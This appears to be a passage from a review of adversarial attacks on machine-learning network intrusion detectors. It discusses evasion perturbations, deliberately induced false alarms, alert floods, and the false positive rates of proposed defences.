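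Atif and Ali describe their results as an upper bound on robustness, but true robustness could be higher or lower. Impossible changes overstate the attack's success. An attacker who aimed for a nearby harmless flow instead of the overall average might succeed more often.

Attacks of this kind are awkward for some methods of reducing false alarms. Ahmad and Ahmed (2026), in *BARS*, select features before training a detector, and prefer those whose average in attacks is furthest from the average in harmless traffic. For feature $j$, with harmless average $\mu_{0,j}$ and average $\mu_{c,j}$ in attack class $c$, the score is

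$$S_j = \sum_{c}|\mu_{c,j}-\mu_{0,j}|$$

They then skip features that closely duplicate ones already on the list. Compared with an earlier method that measures distance from the average of all traffic, this lowered the FPR by a relative 15% to 23% on datasets with more attacks than harmless flows. In their example, an FPR of 1% on ten million harmless flows a day means 100,000 false alarms. Reducing that by a fifth would leave 80,000.

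Ahmad and Ahmed assume that attackers don't adapt. If attackers move each of their flows a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way to the average harmless flow, each difference in the formula shrinks to $1-\varepsilon$ times its original size. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the features chosen for their large differences would differ by only half as much. A feature like time-to-live could also score highly because it differs a great deal between the machines in a simulated network.

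### Alarms that attackers cause on purpose

An attacker may also want to cause false alarms. In *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, Hossain and Moriano (2026) tested both evasion and false-alarm attacks on detectors for the Controller Area Network (CAN), which connects the electronic control units in a car. Each message, or frame, has up to eight bytes of data and no proof of who sent it. The detectors used those bytes to judge each frame on its own.

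The researchers used recordings from a real vehicle with about 1.5 million harmless frames and 50,000 malicious ones. They used a neural network to calculate small changes of at most 5 per byte, on a scale from 0 to 255, and then tried the same kind of changes on four tree-based detectors. The table shows results for the strongest attack, PGD, on recordings in which the attacker sends false messages that the reverse light is on.

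| Detector | Attack frames missed, unaltered | Attack frames missed, altered | Altered harmless frames flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.8% | 95% | 1.4% |
| Random forest | 1.7% | 93% | 0.5% |
| Extra trees | 1.8% | 50% | 0.3% |
| XGBoost | 2.1% | 93% | 1.0% |
| Neural network | 11% | 46% | 0.4% |

Across all the recordings, altered harmless frames raised false alarms at most 1.8% of the time, while the detectors missed up to 100% of altered attacks on one set of recordings and up to 99.7% on another. Hossain and Moriano therefore consider the detectors robust against induced false alarms, but 1.8% is 18,000 false alarms per million altered harmless frames, which may be enough for an attacker who wants a driver or manufacturer to distrust the detector. The 1.8% rate comes from the neural network on recordings of false engine-temperature messages, where it had raised no false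 alarms before the changes.

The neural network's 100% miss rate on those engine-temperature recordings comes from only six altered frames, and it had already missed all 88 of the original malicious frames, so some of the reported evasion existed before anyone altered a frame. The changes also keep the frames valid but may change their meaning. An altered attack frame might no longer affect the car, and an altered "harmless" frame might not be harmless.

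An attacker can overwhelm analysts without fooling the model, by launching many clumsy attacks that deserve an alarm and hiding a serious one among them. The detector's FPR doesn't rise, because every alarm is correct. Suppose a team can check 100 alarms a shift and normally receives 100. If an attacker provokes 900 more and analysts pick which to check at random, the chance that they check the alarm for the serious attack falls from 100% to 10%.

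*Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) recounts that in March 2001 the FBI warned about Stick, a program that flooded detectors with bogus alerts. The paper proposes grouping related alerts and limiting how many are sent in a given time, although any such limit could hold back an important alert. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* describes a "Nuisance" attacker who repeatedly triggers alarms so that administrators will disable or ignore them before another attack.

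Real attackers have used floods as a distraction. *An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security* (2023) refers to three incidents in which denial-of-service attacks drew analysts away from stealthier ones, and NCSA's incident reports also mention the tactic.

*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) describes informational denial-of-service attacks, which use alerts to distract operators from a more serious attack. In its example, an attacker repeatedly tries wrong passwords on a database while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The paper proposes making some categories of alert less noticeable, so that an operator can finish examining one alert before another interrupts. In simulations, this reduced the risk by up to 20%. The simulated operators were based on general psychological findings about stress and attention, so the result needs testing on people.

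### When one score combines everything

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, proposed a single score for robustness after testing fifteen detectors against eight evasion methods on data combined from several network benchmarks. The attacks changed feature values to fool one neural network, and Alatawi then tested the altered samples on the other detectors.

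The Robustness Index combines balanced accuracy ($BA$), an F1 score averaged over the classes ($F1$), and the attack success rate ($ASR$), which is the share of disguised attacks that pass as normal:

$$RI = \frac{BA + F1 - ASR + 1}{3}$$

Alatawi doesn't list false positive rates, but they follow from the other scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and $1-\text{FPR}$, so

$$\text{FPR} = 1-(2\times BA-\text{recall})$$

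The next table uses this formula, with the index estimated from the rounded scores and the size of the test set. The last row shows a hypothetical detector that flags everything.

| Detector | Undisguised attacks caught | Disguised attacks caught | FPR | Robustness Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 98% | 75% | 5–6% | 0.85 |
| XGBoost | 97% | 48% | 1–2% | 0.74 |
| Random forest | 97% | 29% | about 1% | 0.66 |
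| Neural network used to create the attacks | 92% | 18% | 1–2% | 0.59 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 97% | 20% | 65% | 0.37 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.58 |

The index can hide false positives. A detector that flags everything scores almost the same as a neural network with a false positive rate of 1% or 2%. Flagging everything brings the attack success rate down to zero, which makes up for much of the loss in the other two parts of the index.

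LightGBM has the highest index of the fifteen, but it also flags several times as many harmless flows as the random forest. With 1,000 undisguised attacks in 1,000,000 flows, it would catch about ten more attacks than the random forest and raise at least 40,000 more false alarms. If all the attacks were disguised, it would catch about 460 more than the random forest. Part of its resistance may come from flagging more traffic in general. Some malware benchmarks set every detector to the same FPR, but Alatawi didn't, so we can't tell from the results how much of the resistance comes from this.

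XGBoost missed about half the disguised attacks here, as did many other detectors, and the neural network used to create the attacks missed most of them. Atif and Ali's disguises didn't target any particular model, so these results don't contradict theirs, but the ranking of detectors does depend on how researchers disguise the attacks.

### Detectors that look for disguises

A team can add a second detector that looks for signs of disguise, rather than make the original one harder to fool. The second detector also needs a low false positive rate.

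Alatawi trained a group of LightGBM models to sort flows into normal, attack and disguised attack. The group classified only 3% of disguised attacks as normal. The average for the original detectors was 56% according to the main text and 41% according to the abstract, and the other published scores fit the higher figure. The new system's index is 0.98, but its balanced accuracy and F1 are consistent with an FPR of up to about 3%, or 30,000 false alarms per million harmless flows. Alatawi also trained and tested the system on the same eight evasion methods. Another of Alatawi's models identified the evasion method 97% of the time, so the methods leave recognisable traces, and a new method might leave different ones.

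Debicha and colleagues placed a filter in front of their detectors. It combines the outputs of 13 small models, one for each feature. With the better of two combination methods, average detection of disguised attacks rose from 49–64% to 63–74%, depending on the detector. The team says that performance on ordinary traffic stays the same because the original detector doesn't change. But the filter can stop harmless traffic before it reaches the detector, and the team doesn't report how often this happens. Each model's influence depends on its recall, so a model that labelled all traffic as disguised would have the most influence.

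Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, report false positives. They defend an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses normal traffic and then reconstructs it. Traffic that it reconstructs badly counts as suspicious. The PANDA attack changes only the time between packets so that the reconstruction error looks normal.

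Their first detector measures how much of the error comes from the timing. If $E_{\text{time}}$ is the error in the timing data and $E_{\text{total}}$ the error in all the data, it flags a group of 235 packets when

$$\frac{E_{\text{time}}}{E_{\text{total}}} \ge 0.16$$

A disguise that changes only the timing tends to concentrate the error in the timing features. The second detector is a smaller autoencoder that learns what normal timing looks like.

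| Detector | Clean groups wrongly flagged | FPR | Disguised groups caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of error in timing | 2 of 39,058 | 0.005% | 99.7% |
| Timing autoencoder | 1 of 1,342 | 0.07% | 98.6% |

These rates are very low, but the FPR on ordinary traffic could be different. "Clean" seems to mean undisguised rather than harmless, since the paper gives clean scores for a spoofing attack. Either way, most false alarms would come from the original autoencoder. Its threshold is set so that 5% of the harmless training traffic exceeds it, which would mean about 50,000 false alarms per million harmless groups.

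The averages also hide poor results on one device, a smart light bulb, where the first detector caught only 28% of disguised port scans and 24% of disguised attempts to identify running services. Bunzel and Siwakoti assume that the attacker doesn't know about the new detectors. Both detectors look only at timing, so an attacker who changed something else might avoid them.

Saving the altered packets to a file undid much of the disguise, because the researchers had to round the times to whole microseconds and keep the packets in order. The reconstruction error returned almost to its original, suspicious level. The first detector's results come from altered packets that existed only in memory. The second detector used the saved packets, but the original autoencoder would probably have flagged many of those on its own.
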